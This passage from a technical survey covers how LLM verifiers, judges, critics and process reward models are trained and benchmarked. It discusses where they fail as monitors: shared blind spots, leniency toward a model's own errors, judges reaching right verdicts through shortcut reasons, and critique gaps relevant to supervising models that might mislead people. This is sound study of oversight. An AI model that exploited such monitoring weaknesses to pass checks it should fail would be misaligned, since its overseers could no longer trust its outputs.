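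Suppose, for example, that there are eight analyses and the threshold is two. Two analyses give the proof 0 and the other six give it 1. If the meta-verifier confirms both low scores, the label is 0. If it confirms one, the proof goes to an expert or is thrown out. If it confirms neither, the label is 1.

Repetition helps because one analysis often misses a subtle fault. If a single analysis has a 30% chance of finding it, eight independent analyses have a 94% chance of finding it at least once and a 74% chance of finding it at least twice. In the last two training rounds, this procedure replaced human annotation entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments, but give no figures.

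### Shared blind spots

The 94% figure holds only if each analysis has an independent chance of finding the fault. If the verifier never recognises a certain kind of error, running more analyses won't help. The proof then gets a label of 1, and the next verifier learns to accept that error. The risk is greater because the generator in each round starts from the verifier's weights, and the next verifier starts from a model that combines the skills of generating and verifying proofs.

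Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out how much such blind spots limit repeated checking. Suppose a system accepts a proof only if every check approves it, and the checks never reject a correct proof. Let p be the share of proofs that are correct and b the share of wrong proofs whose faults the verifier can never see. However many checks there are, the share of accepted proofs that are correct can't exceed

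p / (p + (1 − p) × b)

If half the proofs are wrong and b is 5%, the limit is 0.5 / 0.525, or about 95%. Han recommends using a different kind of checker, such as a model from another family or an external tool, over adding more checks of the same kind.

The verifier that Kong and colleagues trained shows that checks can be far from independent in practice. A single review accepted 23% of flawed proofs. Requiring eight reviews to agree reduced this only to 15%, whereas eight independent reviews would have accepted fewer than one in 100,000. Most of the flawed proofs that one review accepted were therefore accepted by all eight.

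Models also seem to have particular trouble catching their own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision-language models on wrong answers to questions about medical images. After adjustment for each model's general leniency, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if the answer was its own. Those were small models on a different task, but there are similar reports from mathematics. *QED* (2026), a proof-writing system, first used one model to write and check proofs in separate calls. The model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs, so the developers made the checking more independent. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of hard contest problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching errors in its own solutions than in those of the other models tested.

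DeepSeek's contest results are useful here because mathematicians outside the training loop graded the proofs. For each problem, the system began with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each. It then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passed all 64 checks. The same model wrote and checked the proofs. The mathematicians found that it fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

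For every fully solved problem, the proof had passed all 64 checks, and on the others the generator usually identified real faults in its own proof. The checks were good enough to guide the search on these problems, despite any blind spots the models shared. But there were only 24 problems, and the search took a lot of compute, with 4,096 analyses per problem before the first revision. DeepSeek also didn't enter a version trained without the meta-verifier, so the results don't show how much meta-verification contributed.

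A proof assistant such as Lean avoids the problem of shared blind spots because a program checks every step. But the proof must first be written in a formal language, and Huang and colleagues point out that this translation can take a lot of computation.

### Judges with the right verdict and the wrong reasons

Pairwise judges have the same weakness, and it may be worse because they choose between only two answers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured it by comparing judges' reasons with those of human experts. They had GPT-5 split each expert's explanation for preferring one answer into separate, concrete reasons. The judge being tested listed its five main reasons and gave a verdict. Another language model then matched the two lists one to one, so that a single vague reason couldn't count several times. A judge's rationale consistency is the average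 share of the human reasons that it also gives.

In one example, a user asks for advertisements of at most 100 characters for something called "Tips". The expert preferred response B and gave four reasons. Response A left out the name, broke the length limit and used hashtags, while B failed to mention playing in advance, which the user had asked for. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. The reasons o3 gave matched three of the expert's four, while o3-mini's matched none. The smaller model praised B's emojis and labels and accepted, without counting, B's statement that the advertisements were under 100 characters.

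Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. The verdicts of o3 and o3-mini were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower. The paper calls this gap "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model hiding its real aims during training. But a judge that relies on shortcuts would behave the same way without any hidden aims.

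Training the judge on verdicts alone made its reasons worse. The table compares the judge before training, after training with a reward for the verdict, and after training with that reward multiplied by a reward for matching the human reasons.

| Measure | Before training | Verdict only | Verdict × reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, general tasks | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
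| Reasons that praise one response without comparing | 18% | 62% | 0.05% |

Both kinds of training taught the judge to match human verdicts on the training data about equally well. But the judge trained only on verdicts increasingly gave reasons like "Response B is more detailed". Wang and colleagues suggest that it often picked the winner first and then found something to praise.

Rewarding the reasons also made verdicts more accurate on new tests. On JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons about knowledge and reasoning, the larger of two judges scored 82.0%, up from 75.7% with the verdict-only reward, and the smaller scored 79.1%, up from 70.0%. These gains are stronger evidence of better judging than the rise in rationale consistency, which the training rewarded directly and which barely carried over to creative writing. A chat model trained against the larger judge scored 69.1% on Arena-Hard-V2's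 creative-writing questions, compared with 62.0% for one trained against the verdict-only judge. However, that benchmark also uses a language-model judge, which models can learn to mislead.

Multiplying the reward for reasons by the reward for the verdict matters here, as it did at DeepSeek. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge learned to give verdicts that contradicted them. DeepSeek's meta-verifier penalises invented faults but not missed ones, whereas the reason reward for judges penalises missed reasons but not invented ones that come after all the reasons matching the human expert's. The reason reward also gives no credit for a sound reason that the expert didn't think of, and it requires human explanations for every training example.

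When a verifier's reasons make precise claims that can be checked, a program can do part of the meta-verifier's job. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) studied models that look for security holes in code, and found that the reasoning was flawed as often for right verdicts as for wrong ones. In one example, a model correctly reported that a program uses memory after releasing it, but named the wrong line because it relied on an out-of-date comment. A language-model judge that checked the explanation relied on the same comment. A developer who trusted the explanation might have repaired the wrong line. Hu and colleagues require the model to fill in a structured record of every memory operation it relies on, and check most of the entries against the code with ordinary programs. Their system caught 87% of the reasoning errors that language-model judges had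 missed in free text.

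## Critics for coding agents

DeepSeek used a third model to check whether its verifier's criticisms were true. Developers of critics for code can instead let the generator read a critique and revise its program, then run tests to see whether the revision works. This measures whether the critique was useful, which isn't quite the same as whether it was true.

Some evaluators of code read the record of a coding agent's whole run, which can be much longer than the finished program. The agent opens files, runs commands and edits code in a loop, sometimes for hundreds of steps. The names for these evaluators are as inconsistent as they are elsewhere. For example, one team's "critic" returns only scores, while another team's "verifier" writes an analysis.

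### Reward by successful revision

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic for competitive-programming code with a method they call CTRL. One round of training works like this:

1. The generator, whose weights never change, writes a program.
2. The critic reads the problem and the program, but not the test results, and writes eight critiques. Each contains an analysis, suggestions and a verdict of correct or incorrect.
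3. The generator writes one revised program for each critique.
4. A critique earns 1 if its revised program passes all the unit tests, and 0 if it doesn't.
5. GRPO makes critiques with above-average rewards more likely.

Unlike with CriticGPT, people don't rate the text of the critiques. Some critiques get credit by luck, because the generator would have fixed the program anyway, but subtracting the group's average keeps this from benefiting any particular kind of critique in the long run. The team first tried PPO, but its value function couldn't reliably predict how good a critique would be.

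The critic and the generator both started as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. Before reinforcement learning, the critic learned to imitate critiques written by a model that had been given the test results. The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems. The middle columns are percentages of all problems.

| Critic | Wrong programs fixed | Right programs broken | Final pass rate |
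|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.88% |
| Untrained | 2.30% | 1.82% | 8.36% |
| After imitation | 3.52% | 3.03% | 8.36% |
| GPT-4o | 4.85% | 2.06% | 10.67% |
| CTRL | 4.73% | 0.85% | 11.76% |
| CTRL, five rounds of critique | 9.21% | 0.85% | 16.24% |

Recognising a wrong program and helping to repair it are evidently different skills. Training the critic by imitation made it better at telling right programs from wrong ones, raising its average F1 from 61.2 to 68.6. But the final pass rate didn't improve, because the critic's advice broke nearly as many programs as it fixed. Reinforcement learning raised the F1 only slightly, to 69.1, but increased the pass rate by 3.4 points.

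The critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger generator than the one it was trained with, raising GPT-4o's pass rate from 20.61% to 25.45% after five rounds. Xie and colleagues present this as evidence for scalable oversight, since a weaker model helped a stronger one. The gains were smaller on easier problems. On LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, GPT-4o did slightly better with the untrained critic (35.5%) than with CTRL (34.1%).

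These results don't separate the effect of the critic's advice from the effect of its verdict. A system could ignore the advice, keep the programs that the critic judges correct and replace the rest with fresh attempts. Xie and colleagues compared this approach with revision only in a simulation. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) gives a reason to test it with real models. It found that small code models did no better with feedback on their failed programs than when they started again from scratch. Showing a model only its failed program led to worse results than a fresh start, and adding facts from the test results only offset that loss. A successful revision is therefore weak evidence that a particular critique helped.

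### Advice during a run

A critic that reviews only the finished program can't stop an agent from spending a hundred steps on the wrong idea. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 4 and 8 billion parameters to advise larger agents every 5 or 10 steps, without changing the agents' weights. The critic reads the task, the agent's recent steps and its own earlier advice. It checks for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a step or misunderstanding the problem, and adds a sentence or two of overall guidance. After step 100 of 150, its prompt also includes an instruction to prioritise getting the agent to submit its work.

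The critics first learned to imitate critiques by Claude Opus 4.6. After this training, a language-model judge rated 29% of the small critic's guidance as both correct and specific, compared with 67% of Opus's, in a sample of 132 critiques. Most of the small critic's remaining guidance pointed in the right direction but was too vague.

The second stage of training therefore concentrated on the guidance. The 4-billion-parameter critic wrote ten critiques at each point in a run, and Opus, as the judge, picked the best and the worst. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, then made the critic more likely to write critiques like the preferred one. The team lacked the computing resources to do this for the larger critic. Neither stage used the run's outcome, so these critics learned to write advice that Opus would write or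 approve of, while CTRL's critic learned to write critiques that led to working code.

The benchmark was SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects. An agent resolves an issue if its changes pass hidden tests.

| Agent | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | Best trained critic | Gain over no critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.4% | 5.6 points |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 26.2% | 6.2 points |
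| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 29.4% | 10.4 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 14.8% | 11.8 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 34.8% | 14.4 points |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 37.6% | 16.0 points |

All six gains are statistically significant, but they are slightly overstated because the table reports the trained critic that did best for each agent on these same issues. An untrained critic gave most agents little help, so the training mattered. None of the agents was a frontier model in 2026, and the results don't show whether a small critic could help the strongest agents.

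Some of the benefit may come from getting agents to finish rather than from judging their code. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted its work in only 36% of runs on its own and in 83% with the best critic, which probably accounts for much of its 16-point gain. This can't explain the gain for Qwen3-32B, which resolved more issues with its best critic while submitting less often. A critic can also save more money than it costs. With the larger critic, Qwen3-Next-80B took fewer steps, and the total cost per issue fell from $0.08 to $0.03.

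### A "critic" that returns scores

OpenHands, which makes an open-source coding agent, uses the word "critic" for a 4-billion-parameter model that reads an agent's run and estimates the probability that the run will succeed. The model, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, does not write criticism.

Most real requests don't come with unit tests that could label a run as a success or failure, so Wang and colleagues used what happened to the agent's code afterwards. Their main measure, code survival, is the share of the agent's lines that remain in the final merged change. For the best version of the model, they labeled a run a success only if every line survived.

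Only about 4% of the 152,000 pieces of work in the dataset had a survival label. To learn from the rest, the team had OpenAI's o3 label them for 24 features, such as misunderstood intent, insufficient testing and user frustration. The model learned to predict these features along with success.

Wang and colleagues measured their model by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. Their model got 0.69 on real outcomes, while a version trained only on benchmark runs with unit tests got 0.45. The better model is useful but far from reliable, since it ranks nearly a third of such pairs in the wrong order.

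The model also chose among eight attempts at each SWE-Bench Verified issue. On the 148 issues where some attempts succeeded and others failed, its choice was right 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. It therefore resolved about 24 more issues than random choice would, which raises the resolve rate across all 500 issues by 4.7 percentage points. The additional labels made a large difference, since a version trained only to predict survival was right 63.6% of the time.

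The OpenHands critic is a verifier by the definitions used here, because it returns a probability of success for the work as a whole. *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026), the OpenHands announcement, uses both terms, describing a verifier "implemented as a small, fast critic model". Success here means that the code survives, which isn't the same as being correct. A bug survives if nobody notices it, and users may delete correct code because their plans changed.

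*The Verification Stack* (Wang and Smith, 2026) describes how OpenHands uses the score. A low score can stop a run early or make the agent try again before a person sees the result. The paper also calls OpenHands' code-review bot a verifier, though the bot is closer to a critic in this report's terms because it writes comments on pull requests. OpenHands' use of "critic" and "verifier" is nearly the reverse of this report's.

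One OpenHands feature falls between a score and a critique. According to the documentation page *Critic (Experimental)*, users can have OpenHands send the agent an automatic message if the predicted chance of success falls below 60%, or if the predicted probability of a particular problem exceeds 75%. The message might include "Insufficient Testing (82%)" and a request that the agent review its work. An agent can act on this, but the message comes from a template and doesn't specify which test is missing.

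### A "verifier" that writes an analysis

Hu and Chong (2026) call SWE-Critix a verifier, but it writes an analysis of an agent's run before answering yes or no to whether the agent resolved the issue. It is a hybrid of a critic and a verifier, like DeepSeek's proof verifier.

Its training began with pairs of runs on the same issue, one successful and one failed. GPT-5.5 compared the runs in each pair and, for each run, wrote an analysis of what it did and why it succeeded or failed. A model with 30 billion parameters learned to imitate 10,390 of these analyses. It then went through reinforcement learning on a much larger set of runs, with a reward of +1 if its verdict matched the unit test results and −1 otherwise.

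| Stage | Accuracy | Successful runs accepted | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57% | 85% | 0.3% |
| After imitation | 66% | 67% | 62% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78% | 85% | 64% |

Accuracy is a misleading measure of these stages because 66% of the test runs were successful. A program that always answered yes would score 66%, the same as the model after imitation. But the program would catch none of the failed runs, and the model caught 62% of them. The untrained model behaved much like the program but scored lower because it often failed to give its verdict in the required format.

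Reinforcement learning mostly taught SWE-Critix to stop rejecting successful runs, and after training it still accepted 36% of the failed ones. On the smallest of the three groups of test data, its final accuracy was 62%, lower than the 68% it would have scored by always answering yes. All the runs came from one agent, so the results don't show how well SWE-Critix would judge runs from other agents.

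Because the reward depends only on the verdict, the analysis is unsupervised during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek added a meta-verifier to address the same problem. Hu and Chong haven't tested whether the analyses are coherent and based on evidence, and list this as future work.

Test runs can supply some supervision for a critic's written diagnosis. *ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) trains a critic to write a short diagnosis before predicting whether a program will pass. For failed programs, training also rewards the critic for matching the type of failure, such as a timeout or a missing import. This reward can correct a diagnosis that blames an import for a timeout, but it can't check a claim about which loop was too slow.

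### Where the four systems fit

Hu and Chong classify evaluators of coding agents in a table. The columns separate outcome evaluators, which assess only the final result, such as the submitted code, from process evaluators, which also assess how the agent got there. The three rows are untrained evaluators, trained evaluators that return a number, and trained evaluators that write text. CTRL is not in their table, but it belongs with the outcome evaluators because it assesses only a finished program. The version below includes only a few examples.

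| | Outcome | Process |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | LLM-as-a-Verifier | SWE-PRM |
| Trained, returns a number | SWE-Gym's verifier | OpenHands critic |
| Trained, writes text | CTRL | "Steer, Don't Solve" critics, SWE-Critix |

"Process" has a broader meaning here than in "process reward model" (PRM). The OpenHands critic reads the steps of a run but scores the run as a whole, so it isn't a PRM. Despite its name, SWE-PRM, a prompted system from 2025, isn't a PRM either, because it writes text about an agent's errors. Gandhi and colleagues adapted its prompt for their critics.

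The systems in the table's bottom row also differ in how they are trained, which the table doesn't show. CTRL's critic is rewarded when a revision works, Gandhi and colleagues train their critics on a stronger model's advice and preferences, and SWE-Critix is rewarded for reaching the right verdict. All three write text about code, but only CTRL's training tests whether the text helps fix the code.

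### Useful critiques and true ones

One of CTRL's critiques shows that a critique's usefulness doesn't always depend on its accuracy. The coding problem is to count the substrings of a string of 0s and 1s that contain at most *k* zeros or at most *k* ones. The generator's program counts the substrings that meet each condition and adds the two totals, so it double-counts substrings that meet both. For the string "01" with *k* = 1, it returns 6 instead of 3.

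The critique correctly mentions the overlap but falsely claims that the program fails to consider every substring. It then recommends looping over all substrings and checking whether either condition holds. A generator that followed this recommendation would get the right count even if it had misunderstood the original bug, and CTRL's reward would credit the false claim along with the good advice.

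The critic's prompt prohibited direct solutions, but the critic described an entire algorithm in words. That algorithm is slower than the one in the original program. On LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of the programs revised with CTRL timed out, compared with 10.5% of the originals. Xie and colleagues attribute the increase to more comprehensive solutions, but recommending slower algorithms could also contribute.

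False criticism can do harm. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) gives an example in which a model had correctly answered 17 to a geometry problem. A reviewer confidently objected that some of the circles would coincide, and the model changed its answer to 7. CTRL's reward would discourage a critique like this because the revision fails.

The same reward is also zero for a critique that is true but too hard for the generator to use. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) found that larger generators improved more than smaller ones on writing tasks after reading identical critiques. A judge rated critiques from larger critics more highly, but these critiques didn't reliably lead to larger improvements. Training a critic on revisions therefore partly fits it to the generator that makes them.

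Some developers reward critics for other qualities as well as a successful revision. *RefCritic* (2025) adds a reward for correctly judging whether the original solution was right. *SCOPE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for a well-structured critique that lists what a program must do, what it gets wrong and which unusual inputs to check. With SCOPE's critic, a coding model solved 39.4% of a set of LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 20.6% alone and 36.6% with an earlier feedback method. Neither reward guarantees that the individual criticisms are true. A critic can correctly judge that a solution is wrong but cite a fault that isn't there, and SCOPE's example critiques came from another model, so they may contain errors too.

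### Critiques that supply the solution

A critic can also raise the success rate by doing the generator's job. Gandhi and colleagues found this when they used Claude Opus 4.6 itself as the critic. They tried a detailed prompt, which let Opus recommend specific commands and code, and a high-level prompt, which didn't.

| Critiques from Opus | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 20.0% |
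| High-level | 26.8% | 38.2% |
| Detailed | 40.6% | 48.0% |

To find out why the detailed critiques worked so much better, the team examined 50 issues where Opus had advised the agent every five steps. With detailed critiques, the agent copied an average of 32% of the lines in its final code changes from the critiques, and more than 30% in 23 of the 50 runs. With high-level critiques, the average was 1%, and only one run exceeded 30%.

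In one run, Opus wrote the corrected version of a function, and the agent copied it exactly and resolved the issue. In another, Opus suggested either changing the existing code or adding a new class. The agent chose the new class, which the reference solution did not have, wrote 46 lines around it and failed.

Gandhi and colleagues call this "backseat driving". Agents resolved 32 of the 50 issues with detailed critiques and 22 with high-level ones, and they attribute the difference to copying. That is plausible, but they don't report how many of the additional successes involved heavy copying. The high-level critiques tripled Qwen3-32B's success rate with almost no copied code, so good advice helped considerably even without copying.

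The team used the high-level prompt to produce training data for its small critics. The prompt forbids commands, code, specific technical approaches and hints about where in the code to look. It limits the critic to one or two sentences per error and tells it to assume the agent is on track unless there is clear evidence of a problem. The reasoning is that Opus can write better code than these agents, but a critic with 8 billion parameters probably can't, so its specific instructions could replace the agent's good decisions with bad ones.

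The evidence for training critics on high-level rather than detailed critiques is weak. Qwen3-32B resolved 13.8% of 500 issues with an 8-billion-parameter critic trained on high-level critiques and 12.6% with one trained on detailed critiques, a difference of six issues. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the figures were 25.2% and 24.6%, a difference of three issues.

The restrictions also didn't hold completely. In one successful run, a trained critic told the agent that the key issue was on line 472 of a file. In another, it repeatedly directed the agent to a specific function, and the agent stopped acting on the advice. The measure of copying wouldn't count this kind of help, because it includes only lines of code that the agent takes directly from a critique.

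## Different evaluators tested on the same task

Developers usually test an evaluator only on the task they built it for, so most published figures for judges, PRMs and critics can't be compared. A few studies have tested different kinds of evaluator on the same task, or one evaluator on several tasks. They help show whether a model that can tell right answers from wrong ones can also find the error, guide a search or write a useful critique.

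### Knowing that an answer is flawed and saying why

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues asked whether a language model that can detect a flawed answer can also explain the flaw to a person. They trained each model on several tasks, including summarising one aspect of a text, predicting whether a summary has a flaw (discrimination) and writing a critique of the summary. Because one model did all of these tasks, they expected the information it used to recognise a mistake in one task to be available to it in the others.

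To put the jobs on one scale, they measured how much each one helps in choosing the better of two answers:

- Generation is the average quality of a single answer, with no choice.
- Discrimination is the quality of the answer that the model rates as less likely to be flawed.
- Critique is the quality of the answer whose critique is less damaging. The model criticises both answers, and a person decides whether each critique is valid and how serious the fault is.

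The discrimination-critique gap is the second result minus the third. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are good. Always choosing the better of two answers would give a good one 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²). If choosing by the model's own ratings gives a good answer 75% of the time, and choosing with its critiques does so 68% of the time, the gap is 7 points. The ratings would then contain information about bad answers that the critiques leave out.

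This matters most when a person sees only the critique. A model might rate a summary as almost certainly flawed because it omits a key fact, yet criticize only the wording. The person would then fix the wording and approve the summary. In its account of the work, OpenAI says the problem is particularly important for supervising models that could try to mislead people.

For summaries, the gap was positive and stayed about the same across five models of increasing capability. The gap varied across synthetic tasks, where a program could check both answers and critiques. It was positive for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the critique must name a condition that the answer breaks, but negative for addition and reading comprehension. The critic benefited from lucky guesses, because it had to name a fault in every answer and the person or program then threw out the false ones. The discriminator had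 no such help, so a negative gap doesn't mean that a model can name faults it can't detect.

A positive gap can also have a harmless cause. Saunders and colleagues point out that a discriminator might recognise the style of a labeler who often writes poor summaries, without noticing any particular flaw.

Despite the gap, the model's critiques helped labelers find flaws. When people hid a flaw in a summary they wrote, labelers found it 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them. The share of the labelers' own critiques that were valid hardly changed (71% and 73%).

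These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models were GPT-3-style and learned only by imitating people, and the summaries were fairly easy to check by hand. McAleese and colleagues found that their critics often caught bugs that their discriminator had confidently missed, and tentatively concluded that training a discriminator doesn't bring out everything a model knows. If so, the gap understates how much the critiques omit.

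### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared PRMs with prompted language models at locating the first error in a solution. The benchmark has 3,400 solutions, written by 12 models, to problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. At least three experts with doctoral-level training had to agree on where the first error was. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three of five experts agreed, so the benchmark leaves out many of the most debatable cases.

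The annotations also show that correct final answers hide more wrong steps on harder problems. Among solutions with right final answers, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. About half of the solutions that an answer checker would have approved on the hardest problems therefore contained flawed reasoning.

The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of an evaluator's accuracy on sound solutions and its accuracy on flawed ones, so it is low if either accuracy is low. On OlympiadBench, a prompted 72-billion-parameter Qwen math model accepted 97.3% of the sound solutions but located the error in only 19.5% of the flawed ones. The arithmetic mean of these two figures is 58.4, but the F1 score is 32.5.

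Zheng and colleagues call the prompted models "critic models". Each one reviewed the solution paragraph by paragraph and ended with the number of the first wrong paragraph. Only this number was scored, so a critic that identified the correct paragraph for the wrong reason got full credit.

| Evaluator in 2024 | Kind | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B, the best existing open PRM | PRM | 42.1 |
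| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on PRM800K | PRM | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Prompted | 19.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Prompted | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Prompted, reasons at length | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | Prompted, reasons at length | 87.9 |

Zheng and colleagues concluded that existing PRMs typically did worse than the best critics, especially on hard problems. But the best critics were also larger or had learned to reason at length. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on human step labels raised its score from 19.9 to 56.5. The critics' advantage is therefore better evidence that size and reasoning help than that prompting works better than training. The obvious next step was to train PRMs that reason.

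### PRMs that reason in text

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a newer kind of PRM, the generative PRM, which is also a critic because it writes a critique of a step before scoring it. The score can be the probability that the model assigns to the word "correct".

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found several faults in reasoning models that they had prompted, but not trained, to check solutions. Some outputs looped until they hit the length limit, and others solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the given solution. Changing a few words of the prompt could move F1 by 3 to 4 points.

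The remedy took very little training. The team had QwQ-32B-Preview check solutions from PRM800K, kept 1,000 written checks whose step verdicts matched the human labels, and fine-tuned models on them, using about 8,000 step labels in total. The resulting PRM, ThinkPRM, scored up to 8 F1 points higher than a conventional PRM trained from the same model on all 712,000 labels. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that a check that reached the right verdicts for bad reasons could still enter the training data, because the filter compared only the verdicts.

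*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) went further and trained a model without step labels. In its method, TIPS, the model reads a solution, reasons about it in text, labels each step and then predicts whether the whole solution is correct. The reward is 1 if this prediction is right and 0 if it isn't. GRPO reinforces the entire response, so the step labels change only because they accompany right or wrong predictions.

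The table shows the scores of some later evaluators, with o1-mini for comparison.

| Evaluator | Source of training labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPRM-14B, reasons in text | A stronger model, PRM800K | 75.8 |
| GenPRM-32B, reasons in text | Sampling and a stronger model | 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, direct scores | Sampling and a stronger model | 78.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | – | 79.3 |
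| GPT-5.4-Instruct, prompted | – | 79.4 |
| TIPS, 4B, reasons in text | Final outcomes only | 85.2 |
| o1-mini, prompted | – | 87.9 |

PRMs have therefore caught up with strong prompted models, and a small one has outscored some of them, though not o1-mini. The 4-billion-parameter model behind the best TIPS result scored 60.3 before training, which used 3,200 solutions. Fan and colleagues also tested two older methods that learn step scores from outcomes without written reasoning. With the same amount of data and a closely related model, these scored 26.7 and 28.6, while TIPS scored 77.7. Written reasoning seems to be what allows training on verdicts to improve a model's ability to locate errors.

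Fan and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation, in the form of a lower limit on how much the written reasoning reveals about the steps:

information about steps ≥ difficulty − verdict error − looseness

All four quantities are in bits. Difficulty is how uncertain the outcome is before the model reasons, verdict error is the uncertainty that corresponds to the model's error rate, and looseness is how uncertain the outcome remains once every step's correctness is known. If right and wrong solutions are equally likely beforehand, the difficulty is 1 bit. An error rate of 10% subtracts 0.47 bits and a looseness of 0.1 subtracts another 0.1, which leaves at least 0.43 bits.

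The limit does not guarantee that the reasoning locates the error, since reasoning that revealed only that some step was wrong would also satisfy it. The case for TIPS therefore depends on its test results.

The formula suggests that the method should work less well when correct steps and a successful outcome are only loosely connected, as in agent runs, where an agent can recover from a bad action. On a benchmark of such runs, TIPS raised the same model's accuracy at finding the first error only from 43.7% to 49.1%.

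Other results differ on how much labels matter. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trained PRMs without labels, and they beat the same base model prompted as a judge on all four parts of ProcessBench. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), whose model gives a probability for each step, concluded that step annotations remain particularly important for this benchmark. The best overall result it reported came from a Qwen PRM trained with many more step annotations.

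A PRM can also be given its earlier verdicts and the steps that come later, as Zhang, Jiao and colleagues do in *GPRM* (2026). A step that looks like a mistake may be a detour that the solution goes on to correct. Adding later steps reduced how often the PRM picked the wrong place for the first error, from 37.6% to 15.7% of cases. When a PRM guides a search, however, the later steps don't exist yet, so the generator has to write them before the PRM can judge.

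The 14-billion-parameter GPRM, which was not trained on agent runs, found the earliest error in 54% of them, compared with 45% for the best method using GPT-4.1. Its ability to check math therefore carried over partly to a different kind of task.

Tools can partly replace training. Zhou and Zhang's Critic, which can call algebra and logic software, scored 74.1 on ProcessBench without training. It trailed the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM by 10 points on GSM8K but led by about 2 on OlympiadBench.

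Even scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. Khalifa and colleagues tested only the two hardest parts and report that their smallest model gained over 70 points. They also report that the 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM did best, so it must have scored above 70. Fan and colleagues list the same model at 53.9 and 52.9 on those parts, so the teams probably scored the task differently.

### One judge in three jobs

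In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the same ten judges, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on three jobs in a benchmark called JETTS. The answers came from eight generators and covered math, coding and instruction following.

In reranking, the judge picks the best of ten finished answers, usually by comparing all 45 pairs. In search, which covers only math and code, the judge compares ten candidate first steps and keeps five. The generator continues each in two ways, and the judge chooses again. In revision, the judge criticises an answer and the generator rewrites it, up to nine times. The judge then picks the best version.

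Reranking and search use the same measure:

helpfulness = (judge's result − default result) / (perfect result − default result)

The default result comes from the answer the generator gives when it always picks the most likely next token. If the default is right 60% of the time, the judge's choice 63% and a perfect choice 80%, the judge gains 3 of a possible 20 percentage points, so its helpfulness is 3/20, or 0.15. A negative value means the judge did worse than the default.

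Revision has no perfect result to compare with, so Zhou and colleagues divide the revised result by the default result and by the same judge's reranking result, and report the smaller ratio. A ratio above 1 would mean that revision beat both the default and reranking.

| Evaluator | Reranking | Search | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 | 0.132 | – |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 0.138 | 0.951 |
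| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 | 0.001 | 0.941 |
| Themis 8B | −0.149 | −0.021 | 0.996 |
| Best whole-answer reward model | 0.113 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | – | 0.195 | – |
| Random choice | −0.193 | −0.139 | – |

Two of the three judges with 70 billion parameters beat the best of three reward models at reranking. The reward models had 8 to 27 billion parameters. The other eight judges did worse than the best reward model. Judges improved results most on instruction following and mostly made them worse on code. On math, none of the judges reliably beat majority voting, which needs no judge.

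One PRM with 7 billion parameters beat every judge at search, including those ten times its size. It was also fairly helpful on code, although it was trained on math. The judges were trained to assess complete answers, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that partial ones were too unfamiliar, especially for small judges. Most judges did better on math when the generator completed each partial solution before it was scored, but so did the PRM.

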